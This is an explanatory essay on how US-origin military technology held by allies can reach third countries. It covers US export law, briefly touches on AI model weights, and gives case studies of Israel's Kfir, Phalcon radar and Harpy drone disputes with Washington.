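# Onward Diversion: When Technology Held by an Ally Reaches a Third Country

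## What onward diversion is and how the law tries to prevent it

Onward diversion occurs when technology held by a friendly state reaches a third country against the wishes of the country the technology came from. Governments share military and industrial technology with their allies by selling them fighter aircraft, licensing their factories to build missiles, and letting companies ship them machine tools and computer chips. They also lose some technology to spies, including those of friendly countries. Either way, the country of origin has to consider whether the technology will stay in the friendly state that obtained it.

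The supplier is the state where the technology originated, such as the United States, even if a spy took the technology. The holder is the friendly state, or a company or person in it, that has the technology before it moves on. The third country receives the technology from the holder, and is a rival if it is an adversary of the supplier. The holder's government may approve a sale, but a firm may also ship goods without telling anyone, or a rival may recruit an engineer or break into a computer network. Such recruitment and intrusion are called penetration.

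A third country can receive the original item, a product that the holder derived from it, or know-how. The Kfir, a fighter that Israel built in the 1970s around an American jet engine, is a derived product, meaning a system the holder built using the supplier's components, designs or know-how. One of those engines, exported on its own, would be an original item. Know-how is the knowledge needed to design, make or repair such things, and it can be passed on in conversation. Washington claimed a say over Kfir exports because of both the engine and the American know-how in the aircraft, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *U.S. Favors Israel's Sale of Kfir Warplanes to Taiwan*. Derived products cause the most argument, because the holder can fairly regard much of the work as its own.

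### What a buyer of American arms promises

The Arms Export Control Act is the main American statute on arms sales to other governments. Under its section 3, *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code, the government may not sell or lease arms to a country that has not first accepted three duties. The country must use the arms only for the purposes for which the United States furnished them. It must not transfer them to anyone outside its own officers, employees and agents unless the president consents. It must also protect them about as well as the United States would. These duties also cover training and other services, so in principle they extend to some know-how. A separate provision of the U.S. Code attaches the same conditions to arms that the United States gives as grants.

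GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that the promises appear in the letter of offer and acceptance for each sale and in standing agreements between the two governments. In one case GAO describes, an adversarial armed group ended up operating vehicles that the United States had provided, which the State Department treated as a breach of the transfer duty. Another partner breached the security duty by moving American fighter jets to bases that Washington had not approved. In a third case, officials suspected that a partner was using an aircraft for unauthorized purposes, but the State Department found no violation because the letter had never clearly defined the limits on its use. The statute's list of purposes offers little guidance. It includes "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense", but Congress had defined neither as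 of 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*.

The second duty forbids retransfer, which means passing supplied arms or know-how to anyone the supplier has not approved. A holder that wants to pass arms on lawfully must ask first, and the president may agree only if the United States would itself transfer the item to that country. For significant military items, either the holder must also disable the weapon for military use before handing it over, or the new recipient must promise in writing not to pass it on without American consent. Congress also reviews large transfers, generally those with an original cost of at least $14 million for major equipment or $50 million for other defense items. It then has 30 days to block the transfer by joint resolution, or 15 days if the recipient is in NATO or is one of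 five other close partners, including Israel. Higher dollar thresholds apply to most transfers to those allies.

A country that commits a substantial violation loses American credits and may lose the right to buy American arms, including those it has already ordered, until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. But as of 2012, neither the president nor Congress had made the formal finding that triggers this penalty since the major revision of the law in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents preferred to suspend deliveries temporarily. In June 1981, for example, the Reagan administration withheld F-16 fighters from Israel after Israel used American aircraft to bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and it released them in August. GAO counted 158 incidents in the Pentagon's tracker by February 2025, while the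 State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019.

The approval process may be getting lighter. A February 2026 executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Secretary of State 60 days to produce a plan to reduce what it calls the "onerous" process for third-party transfers, with due regard to technology security. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* interprets the order as mostly favoring less regulation. However, an executive order cannot repeal the three duties, because Congress wrote them into statute.

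### A foreign fighter with an American engine

A foreign product with American parts may need American approval before it can be exported, as was the case with Israel's Kfir jet. In early 1977 Israel planned to sell 24 Kfirs to Ecuador for about $150 million. Israel Aircraft Industries made the aircraft, but the engine was a General Electric J79, so the sale needed American approval, which the State Department refused. JTA's *Allon Hopes U.S. Will Reverse Decision to Block Kfir Sale* quotes the department's reason, a policy "going back at least 15 years" of keeping advanced aircraft out of Latin America. The refusal was still a major story in Israel on March 10, when the American embassy in Tel Aviv sent the cable *Sale of Kfir Aircraft to Ecuador* (US Department of State, 1977).

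Nobody in this dispute feared that Ecuador would learn American secrets. The manufacturer had expected routine approval and argued that the American technology in the jet was no longer classified. Some Israelis suspected that American arms makers wanted to keep a competitor out of the market. JTA reported that Washington later favored a sale of the same aircraft to Taiwan while still opposing the one to Ecuador. A supplier can therefore use its veto over American content for general foreign policy purposes, and a refusal is not in itself evidence that the holder was about to leak anything sensitive.

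For arms that the US government itself has sold, current law waives the consent requirement for some built-in components. The waiver applies only if the buyer of the finished weapon is a NATO member, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel or New Zealand. The components must also not be significant military equipment, and the holder must notify Washington within 30 days of the transfer. A fighter sold to Ecuador would still not qualify, however small the American share of its value.

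### Commercial and dual-use goods

Most technology, including machine tools, chips and software, is not a weapon and falls under a second set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. They cover ordinary commercial goods as well as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Unlike the arms statute, which relies on the buyer's promise, these regulations follow the item itself. According to the Bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to goods of American origin "wherever located", with exceptions such as published information.

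Sending a covered item from one foreign country to another is a re-export. So is revealing covered technology or source code to a national of another foreign country, even if both people are in the same office. If a Dutch firm shows American chip-making technology to a Chinese employee in the Netherlands, regulators treat this as a re-export to China, unless one of several exceptions for authorized or screened staff applies. Whether a re-export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

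American regulations generally cover a foreign product if the American parts in it exceed a set share of its value, called the de minimis level. This is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a small group of embargoed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* explain which parts count, broadly those that would need a license, or an exception from one, if sent to the destination on their own. Suppose a German company wants to sell a $100,000 measuring instrument to a customer in China. If the instrument contains $30,000 of such parts, it is over the 25 percent threshold and the company must check whether it needs an American license. If it contains $20,000, the company would normally be free to sell it to China, but a sale to Iran would be over the 10 percent threshold. For some military components bound for China there is no minimum, so a single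 such part brings the whole product under American rules.

The regulations can also cover a derived product with no American parts in it. Under the foreign direct product rules, American jurisdiction extends to certain foreign goods made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from that technology. Each rule has its own list of products, and some also depend on the destination or the buyer. A holder that removes the American components may therefore still need American approval to export the product.

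How strict these rules are depends a good deal on which friendly state holds the technology. In July 2026 the Bureau moved the United Arab Emirates into a more trusted group of countries through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Emirati government agencies and approved companies may now receive advanced computing equipment without a license, while other buyers there still need one. According to the rule, diversion remains a danger, and the Bureau keeps an export control officer in the country to help stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting the new status.

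### When the holder stole the technology

These controls depend on the holder having acquired the technology openly. A state that stole it has not signed a letter of offer and acceptance, so it has not accepted any limit on use, ban on transfer or security standard. The penalties in the arms statute do not apply either, because they punish the breach of an agreement.

The commercial regulations are stronger on paper. Anyone who causes a release of controlled technology, even to himself, needs the same authorization as an exporter would. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that when a database is hacked, the hacker is responsible for the release, not the unwitting owner. By the same logic, a thief who sends the technology on to another country would also be responsible for that re-export.

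But a licensing system depends on people applying for licenses. A government that holds stolen designs would have to reveal the theft to ask permission to pass them on, and it is hard to see why any government would do that. The supplier also has no list of serial numbers to check and no right to inspect, and it may not even know there is anything to look for. If it does find out, a protest could show the thief how it knew.

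The difference matters even when the holder doesn't want to pass the technology on. Suppose a rival's spies get into the holder's defense ministry. If the ministry bought the technology from the United States, it had promised to protect it to roughly American standards, and the United States can demand an explanation. The ministry made no such promise about technology it stole. It may well guard that technology closely for its own reasons, but the United States cannot check.

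### Model weights

Artificial intelligence raises the same question. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. With the model's architecture (the layout of its computations) and enough computing power, they are sufficient to run it. Because the weights are a computer file, a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the copy works equally well. A holder could pass the file on unchanged, which would be a transfer of the original item, or train the model further and pass on the result, which would be a derived product. The weights alone do not supply the know-how needed to train such a model from scratch. Distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs, copies part of the original's ability without access to its weights. American export rules contain an entry for certain weights, including versions modified abroad, whether or not the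 entry is enforced in practice.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that an ally passed technology to a rival vary greatly in the strength of their evidence. The strongest grade is a proven transfer, where a court record, an admission, a recovered item or similar evidence establishes that the technology arrived. A blocked sale, which the supplier stopped before delivery, can show that the holder was willing to sell and that the supplier's controls worked that time, but not that the third country received anything. The Kfir deal with Ecuador was a blocked sale, although Ecuador was not a rival of the United States.

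An official allegation is an accusation that a government or one of its agencies makes on the record without publishing enough evidence to settle it. Officials may have good intelligence that they cannot release, but they may also be trying to win a trade dispute, so the holder's denial deserves consideration.

Press reports based on unnamed sources are the weakest grade of evidence. They are sometimes right and can be the first sign of a real case, but repetition in later articles does not make them more reliable. A recent example of an unconfirmed report concerns the Swedish Gripen fighter, which, like the Kfir, has a General Electric engine. In the spring of 2025, a local news outlet claimed that Washington would not let Sweden re-export the engine to Colombia. Breaking Defense (2025) called this a brief hiccup in the negotiations. On November 14, Colombia signed for 17 of the aircraft,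 according to the Government of Sweden's *Colombia acquires Jas Gripen in major export deal* (2025). The reported veto did not prevent the contract, but American officials may still have objected in private.

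## The Phalcon radar sale: an ally offers its own system to a rival

In July 2000 Israel cancelled a contract to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne early-warning radar developed by an Israeli company. The United States had pressed for the cancellation because it feared that China would use the radar against Taiwan and against American forces coming to Taiwan's defense. It would have had the same fears about an American radar. But Israel maintained that the Phalcon contained no American technology, and American officials came to accept this, so the case is an awkward example of onward diversion.

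### What an early-warning aircraft does

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides low-flying aircraft from a radar on the ground. A radar on a 30-meter mast can detect an aircraft flying at 100 meters only out to about 65 kilometers, however powerful it is. From a height of 9,000 meters, the same radar could detect that aircraft more than 400 kilometers away. An early-warning aircraft carries a large radar and a crew to about that height. The crew track what the radar detects and can direct fighters toward it.

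Elta, a subsidiary of the state-owned Israel Aircraft Industries, developed the Phalcon. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) describes it as a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically, combined with equipment for intercepting signals. The system had a range of about 250 miles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal*, and could track 60 aircraft and ships at once, according to the Jerusalem Center's *The Phalcon Sale to China* (2002). Elta was to install China's system on a Beriev A-50, a modified Russian Il-76 transport.

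China had no comparable aircraft. *Israel Rebuffs U.S. Demand To Cancel China Arms Deal* (Boese, 2000) noted that Taiwan had four American-made Hawkeyes and expected two more in 2004. The Taiwan Strait is less than 200 kilometers wide for most of its length, so a Phalcon flying over the Chinese coast could have watched both the strait and the airspace above Taiwan. According to an analysis republished by the Middle East Institute, New Delhi, US Navy officials also worried that the Phalcon could help the Russian destroyers China had bought find their targets. Those ships carried supersonic anti-ship missiles and were meant mainly to keep American aircraft carriers away from Taiwan.

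A single aircraft would have been much less useful. It could stay in the air for only a limited time, and China would have had to train new crews and rely on Israel for maintenance, as the Arms Control Association pointed out in late 1999. The American warnings about the military balance make more sense for a fleet of four or more than for one.

### One aircraft or eight

The sources disagree on how many aircraft China had ordered, and they value the deal at anywhere from $230 million to $2 billion. Boese describes an agreement to equip four aircraft for about $1 billion. But Egozi wrote in Flight International in April 2000 that the existing contract covered only one, and The Washington Times (2000) reported that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, also spoke of a signed contract for one plane. The first aircraft cost about $250 million, and China had an option on three more, which would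 bring the total to $1 billion. The Moscow Times' *U.S. House to Israelis* mentions options on seven more rather than three, which would bring it to $2 billion. The larger totals therefore seem to include aircraft that China could have ordered but had not.

Most of the reported dates also seem to mark stages of one deal. Kumaraswamy, a scholar at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, places the start of negotiations around 1994 and the formal agreement in July 1996, under Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. During a visit to Moscow in March 1997, Netanyahu persuaded Russia to join the deal. According to the Jerusalem Center, he finalized the sale in Beijing in 1998. Flight International gives 1995 as the year of signing, which fits less well unless it refers to a preliminary agreement.

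Israel raised the idea of the sale with the United States in 1994, according to the Jerusalem Center, and informed it of the sale in June 1996, according to Boese. The Jerusalem Center's article states that Washington neither approved the deal nor registered any objection. But in 2000 a National Security Council spokesperson told Boese that the administration had raised the issue "regularly and repeatedly". Both accounts could be partly true, since officials can express concern in private without lodging a formal objection, and a government that wants to make a sale may take the lack of one as permission. Evron records that Israel also claimed Washington had approved the deal, which is harder to believe because even the Jerusalem Center's article, which is sympathetic to Israel, contradicts it.

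The American position hardened as relations with China deteriorated. In June 1998 President Bill Clinton visited Beijing and spoke of a strategic partnership. In May 1999 an American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and a committee of the House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear and missile secrets. In March 2000 Taiwan elected a president from a party that favored independence. By the time Israel was due to deliver the radar, relations between the United States and China were more hostile than when it had negotiated the sale.

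### From Cohen's visit to the cancellation

The first A-50 landed in Israel on October 25, 1999, and the United States made its opposition public within weeks. JTA's *China-Israel radar deal has Congress worried* reported that China's Foreign Ministry denied planning to buy the radar.

Defense Secretary William Cohen raised the American objection alongside Barak in Jerusalem on April 3, 2000. He said the United States did not support selling China "this type of technology" because it could change the balance in a region where there was already tension between China and Taiwan, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Press conference with Secretary Cohen and Prime Minister Barak in Jerusalem* (2000). Barak answered that he understood American sensitivities but also had to consider the contracts Israel had signed. A week later, Cohen added that the technology might reach Israel's rivals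 in the Middle East through China.

On April 6 the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, and four other senior senators wrote to Barak. Their letter expressed "deep concerns" about Israel's military cooperation with China and implied that the sale could endanger a large aid package, according to *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal* (Boese, 2000). Israel wanted about $17 billion in security assistance as part of a possible peace with Syria. Barak still resisted the pressure when he met Clinton on April 11. When China's president, Jiang Zemin, then visited Israel, Barak hinted to him that Israel would complete the deal, according to Evron.

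The threats became more specific over the spring. A Pentagon spokesman said the dispute was more likely to affect particular technology programs than general support for Israel, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Plans to Punish Israel for China Sales*. At the end of April, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz cited an unnamed Pentagon official as saying that the United States was already delaying arms deals with Israel, according to Al Bawaba's *US Delays Military Deals with Israel in Bid to Block China Sale* (2000). Representative Sonny Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee that handled aid to Israel, proposed withholding $250 million of it, the price of one Phalcon, unless the Pentagon certified that the sale did not threaten American security. Clinton had requested $2.82 billion for Israel that year, and his administration did not want to link the aid to the radar sale.

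Barak agreed to cancel the sale on July 11, the first day of the Camp David peace summit with the Palestinians, and Israel announced the decision the next day. Boese quotes an Israeli official who saw Cohen's visit and the growing opposition in Congress, including among Israel's friends there, as the turning points. Israel's former ambassador to China, Ora Namir, later claimed that the summit had depended on the cancellation, according to Al Bawaba's *China Files Colossal $2-billion Lawsuit Against Israel over Phalcon Deal* (2001). The timing fits her claim, but Israel had enough reason to cancel without such a condition. According to USINFO's *Transcript* (2000) of his press conference, Cohen, who was in Beijing that week, called the cancellation "a decision that Israel made" and denied that it was an attempt to contain China.

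Barak's spokesman initially said that Israel would look for ways to carry out the deal if circumstances changed. Israeli officials raised the idea with the new administration of George W. Bush, which rejected it. In July 2001 Prime Minister Ariel Sharon wrote to Jiang that Israel would not reconsider, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China*.

China then demanded between $1 billion and $2 billion in compensation, and in March 2002 Israel agreed to pay $350 million. Kumaraswamy calculates that this was $160 million more than China had paid in advance, which implies an advance of $190 million, close to the $200 million that Flight International reported. He also mentions a claim that the compensation was only $75 million, but the $350 million figure has more support and also appears in JTA, which reports that Israel returned the aircraft to China without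 the radar.

### Was there American technology in the radar?

If the Phalcon had contained controlled American parts, Washington could have refused permission for the sale, as it had with the Kfir. The Phalcon was going onto a Russian aircraft, so any American content had to be in the radar and its electronics.

When Israel bid for the contract in 1996, it officially notified Washington that the system contained no protected American technology, and the Pentagon never challenged this, according to The Moscow Times. Evron also writes that Washington never challenged the claim, but he relies on a press report from 2000, so he may not be an independent source. Foreign Minister David Levy went further during Jiang's visit, saying, "We did not transfer any American technology or know-how," according to Al Bawaba's *Israel Tries to Calm US over AWACs Deal* (2000).

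Clinton had briefly suggested that the radar might contain American technology. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 12 November, 1999* (1999), he said on November 11, 1999, that the United States raises the matter whenever a friend sells equipment that "might be American in origin", but that he first had to be sure of the facts. The next day the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said that the government had "no reason to believe" the radar contained American-controlled technology, so American law could not prohibit the sale. By May 2000 Boese was reporting that American officials believed there was none. These statements are especially credible because Washington had a strong motive to find such technology. A single controlled component would have given it a legal veto and spared it a public fight over aid. When a reporter asked Cohen about the sale in Jerusalem,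 he did not mention American technology either.

Little technical evidence is public beyond general descriptions of the radar. Air Power Australia's *PLA AWACS Programs* rates the Phalcon as a generation ahead of the American-made early-warning aircraft that Taiwan and Japan were flying. The Phalcon is therefore unlikely to have been a copy of those aircraft's radars, though it could still have used American components or ideas.

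American know-how is harder to rule out than American parts. Shoshana Bryen of the Jewish Institute for National Security Affairs, a Washington think tank, told JTA that "the Israelis tinker with everything they buy from us" and that people disagree about where American technology stops and Israeli technology begins. American money also helped the manufacturer, since Israel could spend a quarter of its American military aid at home and Israel Aircraft Industries was the biggest beneficiary. Elta's engineers may well have learned something from American equipment over the years, but the same could be said of the Israeli arms industry in general, and it is not evidence that this radar contained anything Israel had promised to protect.

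The Phalcon was probably an Israeli system. If so, the case concerns an ally that tried to arm a rival of the United States with its own product, which is weaker evidence of diversion than a sale of American technology would be. Successive Israeli governments pursued the deal, showing that they were willing to sell China a capability that could endanger American forces. But a government that is willing to sell its own products may still keep its promises about another country's, and Israeli officials defended the sale on the grounds that they had kept their promises about American technology. The Cox Report and other sources accused Israel of passing American technology to China in other products, but those allegations need separate evidence.

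### The suspicion of a commercial motive

Many Israelis doubted that Washington's concern was really about Taiwan. *Israel* (Cole 2000), a short item on the website StrategyPage, reported an Israeli claim that the United States wanted to sell China its own AWACS early-warning aircraft. Executives at Israel Aircraft Industries also remembered the Lavi, a fighter that would have competed with the American F-16. Israel cancelled it under American pressure in 1987, eliminating 5,000 jobs.

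Some also accused the United States of hypocrisy. American law had banned military sales to China since 1989, when China crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, but the White House had issued waivers for some $300 million in satellite and encryption equipment. The Moscow Times reported that the United States had also filled $36 million in earlier orders. In JTA's *Israeli Arms Sale to China Sparks Harsh Words but Uncertain Impact*, an official with a pro-Israel group said that Britain, France and Italy had sold or tried to sell China very similar technology. Others pointed out that the United States had sold AWACS to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s over Israel's objections.

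In January 2003 the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that American concerns about Israel's arms trade with China were strategic and that any claim of commercial motives was "unfounded", according to Dawn. At the same briefing he discussed 123 charges that the department had brought against Boeing and Hughes for sharing space technology with China. The government was therefore also acting against American companies whose business with China it evidently considered dangerous.

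A denial from the accused party proves little, but the specific accusation about AWACS is implausible. The 1989 ban prevented American companies from selling early-warning aircraft to China, and Congress was unwilling to lift it. European companies were more likely to benefit if Israel cancelled, since British and French companies had competed for the original order. Levy argued against cancelling because another country would supply the aircraft instead. BAE Systems, the British manufacturer of a rival product, told Boese that its talks with China had been dormant for months.

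The commercial suspicion is more reasonable when applied to Washington's next demand. Until 2000 Israel had to inform the United States of an arms sale only if the equipment included American systems. During the dispute American officials demanded notice of all future exports of Israeli-made arms, according to a Flight International report based on unnamed sources. An Israeli industry source objected that companies from the two countries often competed for the same customers, so the notices could show American firms what their rivals were planning. That is a reason to worry about how Washington might use the information, but it doesn't show that Washington opposed the Phalcon sale for profit.

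### The same radar for India

Washington's later treatment of India also suggests that its main concern was the buyer. On March 5, 2004, Israel signed a $1.1 billion contract to supply India with three Phalcon aircraft, again using Russian planes. The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India Sign Major Arms Deal* describes the sale as having "tacit U.S. blessing". Washington had earlier asked for a delay because it feared provoking Pakistan, but dropped its objections in 2002 as relations between India and Pakistan improved. Some American opposition may have continued after that, because Egozi reported an unofficial American hint against the sale as late as March 2003.

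The Indian version was to be more advanced than the Chinese one, with a radar that could identify targets at longer range. If the United States had been trying to keep the technology from spreading or to protect American manufacturers, it would have had at least as much reason to stop this sale. Kumaraswamy suggests that Washington may have approved it partly to compensate Israel for the lost Chinese contract, which is possible but unproven. Either way, the United States treated China, but not India, as a country it might have to fight.

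### China builds its own

Israel's defense ministry was still calling American opposition to the sale a "mistake" in 2001. It expected China to get a similar capability from Russia or France, or to develop one itself. China did develop its own system, the KJ-2000, which also uses the Il-76 aircraft. Asian Military Review's *May 2011 issue* described the radar as "undoubtedly of Chinese origin" but had little other firm information. The magazine cited unconfirmed reports that the program began in 2001 or 2002 and that the aircraft entered service in 2007.

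The same reports suggest that Israeli know-how helped with transceiver modules, the small units that send and receive the beam in a phased-array radar, and with the production of composite materials. This is the weakest grade of evidence, and it concerns Israeli rather than American know-how. It could still be true, since China had been a paying customer for years, and a customer's engineers can learn something from discussing a radar's specifications even if the radar never arrives. The magazine also credits the Chinese developer's experience with a phased-array radar for ships, which is a simpler explanation.

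The affair therefore counts as a blocked sale. China received an aircraft without its radar and a good deal of money, and there is no proof that it received anything American. In mid-2000 the first Phalcon was within weeks of its final test flights, so if the 2007 date is right, the cancellation made China wait about seven years longer than it would have under the contract. A delay of that length has military value, even though Israel was right that China would eventually get such an aircraft.

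The United States stopped the sale without any legal right to do so. It used Israel's need for aid and advanced weapons as leverage, but this worked only after months of public argument and could not easily be repeated for every export. Washington therefore wanted to hear about sensitive sales before Israel signed them. In August 2000 the two governments began talks that reportedly covered American vetting of Israeli arms sales to China, India, Pakistan and Russia, according to Boese.

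The United States and Israel set up a consultation process, but Evron found no comprehensive change in how Israel controlled its exports at that stage. The defense ministry unit that licensed arms exports was also responsible for promoting them. In January 2003 an unnamed Israeli official said Israel would refrain from exports that harmed American security but would keep selling China some equipment that was readily available elsewhere, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Arms Exports to China of Growing Concern to U.S* (2003). The two governments reached a stricter understanding only in 2005, after a dispute over drones that Israel had already delivered.

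## The Harpy drones: servicing weapons already delivered

The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft that destroys radars by diving into them. Israel Aircraft Industries sold it to China without a public dispute. A dispute began in 2004, when parts of the drones were returned to Israel for work and American officials suspected that Israel would upgrade them before sending them back to China.

### How the Harpy finds a radar

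A radar sends out radio waves, which reveal its position to anyone with a suitable receiver. The Harpy carries such a receiver. A crew launches it from a vehicle behind the battle zone, and it flies by itself to an assigned area and circles there. When its sensor detects a signal, it dives at the source with a 32-kilogram warhead, according to Flight International. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005) gives its range as 500 kilometers, more than enough to cross the Taiwan Strait.

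Other radar-homing missiles, such as the American HARM, are in the air only briefly, so a radar crew can switch off their set and wait for the missile to pass. Flight Daily News pointed out in June 2005 that a HARM also approaches at a predictable speed and from a predictable direction. The Harpy weighs 135 kilograms, flies slowly and uses little fuel, so it can stay overhead for hours. The crew can still save their radar by leaving it off, but then it cannot detect aircraft or guide missiles, which achieves most of the attacker's aim. If a Harpy could find a silent radar, switching the radar off would no longer protect it.

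The Harpy that China bought was an Israeli product. Shichor, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, writes that it contained no American technology, and Flight International reported that none of its subsystems came from the United States. Washington therefore had no legal power to forbid the export, as with the Phalcon.

### When China bought the drones

The published dates for the sale range from 1994 to 2001. American sources told Flight International that China bought the drones in 1994. Shichor places the negotiations in the mid-1990s and writes that Israel had reportedly sold China about 100 drones by 1999, for $55 million to $70 million. Keinon's *Israel, US sign agreement ending tension over drones to China* gives 1999. The Pentagon's 2005 report on the Chinese military dates the transfer to 2001, according to the Arms Control Association.

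A contract in the mid-1990s with deliveries over several years would fit every date but the last. By 2001 Israel had cancelled the Phalcon sale and begun consulting Washington about China, so a delivery that year would have been much more provocative than one in 1999. Most sources point to the 1990s, though a final batch could have arrived later. The press was also careless with dates. Shichor writes that The Washington Times revealed the sale in July 2002, when it reported that several Harpies had appeared at a Chinese military exercise opposite Taiwan. But in August 2005 the same newspaper placed the first sighting in 2003 (The Washington Times, 2005).

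Accounts of the American reaction differ too. Israeli officials said they had exported the drones with American consent, according to Flight Daily News. A wire report on SpaceDaily, summarizing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, said the deal went against Washington's "express wishes". In Shichor's version, Israel reported the deal to the United States, which was upset but did not explicitly object. Derek Mitchell, who directed China affairs at the Pentagon late in the Clinton administration, similarly recalled in The Forward's *Israel Miffed Over Lingering China Flap* that Israeli re-exports to China in those years had caused some concern but little action. Washington thus probably tolerated the sale without approving it. American law did not require its consent, so there was no license application to record its position.

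### Repair or upgrade

Buyers of complex weapons expect the seller to supply parts, overhauls and training for years, and Shichor notes that normal after-sale terms cover all of these. But service also lets the seller pass on newer technology without a new sale. By the time a drone comes back for service, the manufacturer may have stopped making the original sensor and may fit the current one instead, or the customer may pay for a better one. The paperwork can still refer to the old contract, and a foreign government that tolerated the first sale sees only old drones being returned to their owner.

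In January 2003, at American request, Israel suspended all negotiations on arms exports to China, according to Israeli embassy sources cited by Shichor. Later that year it agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy parts and informed Washington. Components probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December the Pentagon believed Israel was going to upgrade them.

Israel said it was supplying parts and refurbishing old drones. American officials feared that Israel would add sensors that could detect switched-off radars, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* (2005). Israel had developed such technology after the sale to China and put it into a new model, which Shichor says it reportedly sold to Taiwan. Evron recounts that Washington also accused senior Israeli defense ministry officials of calling the work maintenance when they knew it was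 an upgrade. Ephraim Sneh, a former deputy defense minister, told The Forward that there had been "a series of mistakes, but our officials did not cheat".

Israel fairly clearly planned an upgrade of some kind. In March 2005 its defense minister, Shaul Mofaz, said that "the fate of the upgrade" remained to be seen, according to Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005). Unofficial Chinese sources also spoke of earlier agreements that entitled China to upgraded drones. Shichor writes that Israel considered the upgrade part of the original deal, which predated its promises to consult Washington. If so, the two governments disagreed less about the work itself than about whether an old contract could cover it. This would not resolve the charge of deceit, because Israel may have believed it had a right to upgrade the drones and still misdescribed what it was doing.

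There is much less evidence that any drone left Israel with new equipment. The Pentagon's 2005 report mentions only maintenance on drone parts in 2003 and 2004, according to The Washington Times, although the Pentagon had good reason to claim more if it could support the claim. The suspicion about sensors comes from unnamed American officials, and no technical evidence for it is public.

Flight Daily News reported a more serious American charge, that Israel had upgraded the drones with technology the United States had shared with it. If true, Israel would have retransferred American know-how, not just improved its own product. The charge could be true even though the original Harpy had no American parts, since the new equipment could have had a different origin. But the other accounts do not make this charge, and Shichor only infers that the Pentagon must have worried about leaks from joint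 work on a still more advanced model. Proof of a retransfer would also have given Washington a legal case under the Arms Export Control Act, but it seems to have relied on bargaining instead.

Reports conflict on what happened to the parts in Israel. Washington at first insisted that Israel confiscate them. In late May 2005 Globes reported a compromise in which Israel would not upgrade the drones and the United States would drop that demand. The story came from a newsletter quoting a senior Chinese source, though an Israeli source told Globes that this was the "general direction". A month later Haaretz reported that Israel would keep the parts and expected to pay compensation, according to the Arms Control Association. Either way, the upgrade is best described as a blocked sale. The original drones were a proven transfer of an Israeli weapon. China still had most or all of them.

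### The sanctions of 2005

The Pentagon responded by shutting Israel out of joint projects. In April 2005 it stopped sharing some information about the new Joint Strike Fighter, later known as the F-35, according to The Forward. In June Haaretz reported that the United States had suspended cooperation with Israel on the aircraft and on advanced equipment for ground troops. The newspaper also said Pentagon officials had stopped answering calls from the Israeli defense ministry, according to AFP's *US Raises Concerns About Israeli Military Sales To China* (2005). The reported reason was fear that China might obtain the technology through Israel, but Washington did not publicly accuse Israel of having passed on anything from the fighter program.

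When AFP asked about the report, Pentagon spokesman Bryan Whitman confirmed only that Washington had raised concerns about sales to China. Israel would neither confirm nor deny the details. But The Washington Times reported that the Pentagon announced in August that it would resume transfers of arms technology to Israel, so it had evidently restricted them earlier.

Haaretz also reported that Washington had demanded details of more than 60 recent security deals between Israel and China. Evron gives the same figure for all defense deals between the two countries up to 2000, which he conservatively values at $1 billion to $2 billion. The Americans may therefore have wanted a history of the whole trade. That would have helped them judge what China already had and shown whether Israel had fully reported earlier sales. The Forward describes an American accusation that Israel had not fully reported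 them.

These were harsh measures for a contract to service some drones, partly because the European Union was considering lifting the arms embargo it had imposed on China in 1989, and Washington was trying to stop it. The Forward reported that European officials pointed to Israel's arms sales, and the Americans assured them that there would be no favoritism. Shichor adds that Israel was easier to pressure than Europe because it depended heavily on the United States. Congress was also losing patience. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred the Pentagon for five years from buying anything from a company that transferred arms to China. For an Israeli arms company with American customers, the ban could have cost far more than the Harpy contract was worth.

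According to Evron, Washington also wanted Israel to remove the officials involved, especially Amos Yaron, the defense ministry's director general. Israel apologized publicly and replaced several senior officials, and Yaron retired later that year. Israeli newspapers partly blamed a feud between Yaron and Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy, who reportedly thought Yaron had not been fully honest about dealings with China. Feith told The Forward that the dispute was about policy and declined to say whether he had asked for Yaron's removal.

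### Consultation or a veto

Mofaz and the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, signed an understanding on August 12, 2005, and their ministries announced it four days later. The text of the understanding is classified. The joint statement, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005), mentions "problems of the past" without naming China or the Harpy.

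In public, both governments described an agreement to consult. Israel's ambassador in Washington, Daniel Ayalon, called "mutual consultation" its major principle. A Pentagon spokesman, Major Paul Swiergosz, said the agreement "doesn't create any veto power for the United States", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* (2005). The same article reports that Israeli officials had not promised to notify Washington before every export or to obtain its approval. Whitman seemed to expect more, since he said American officials would be informed as well as consulted.

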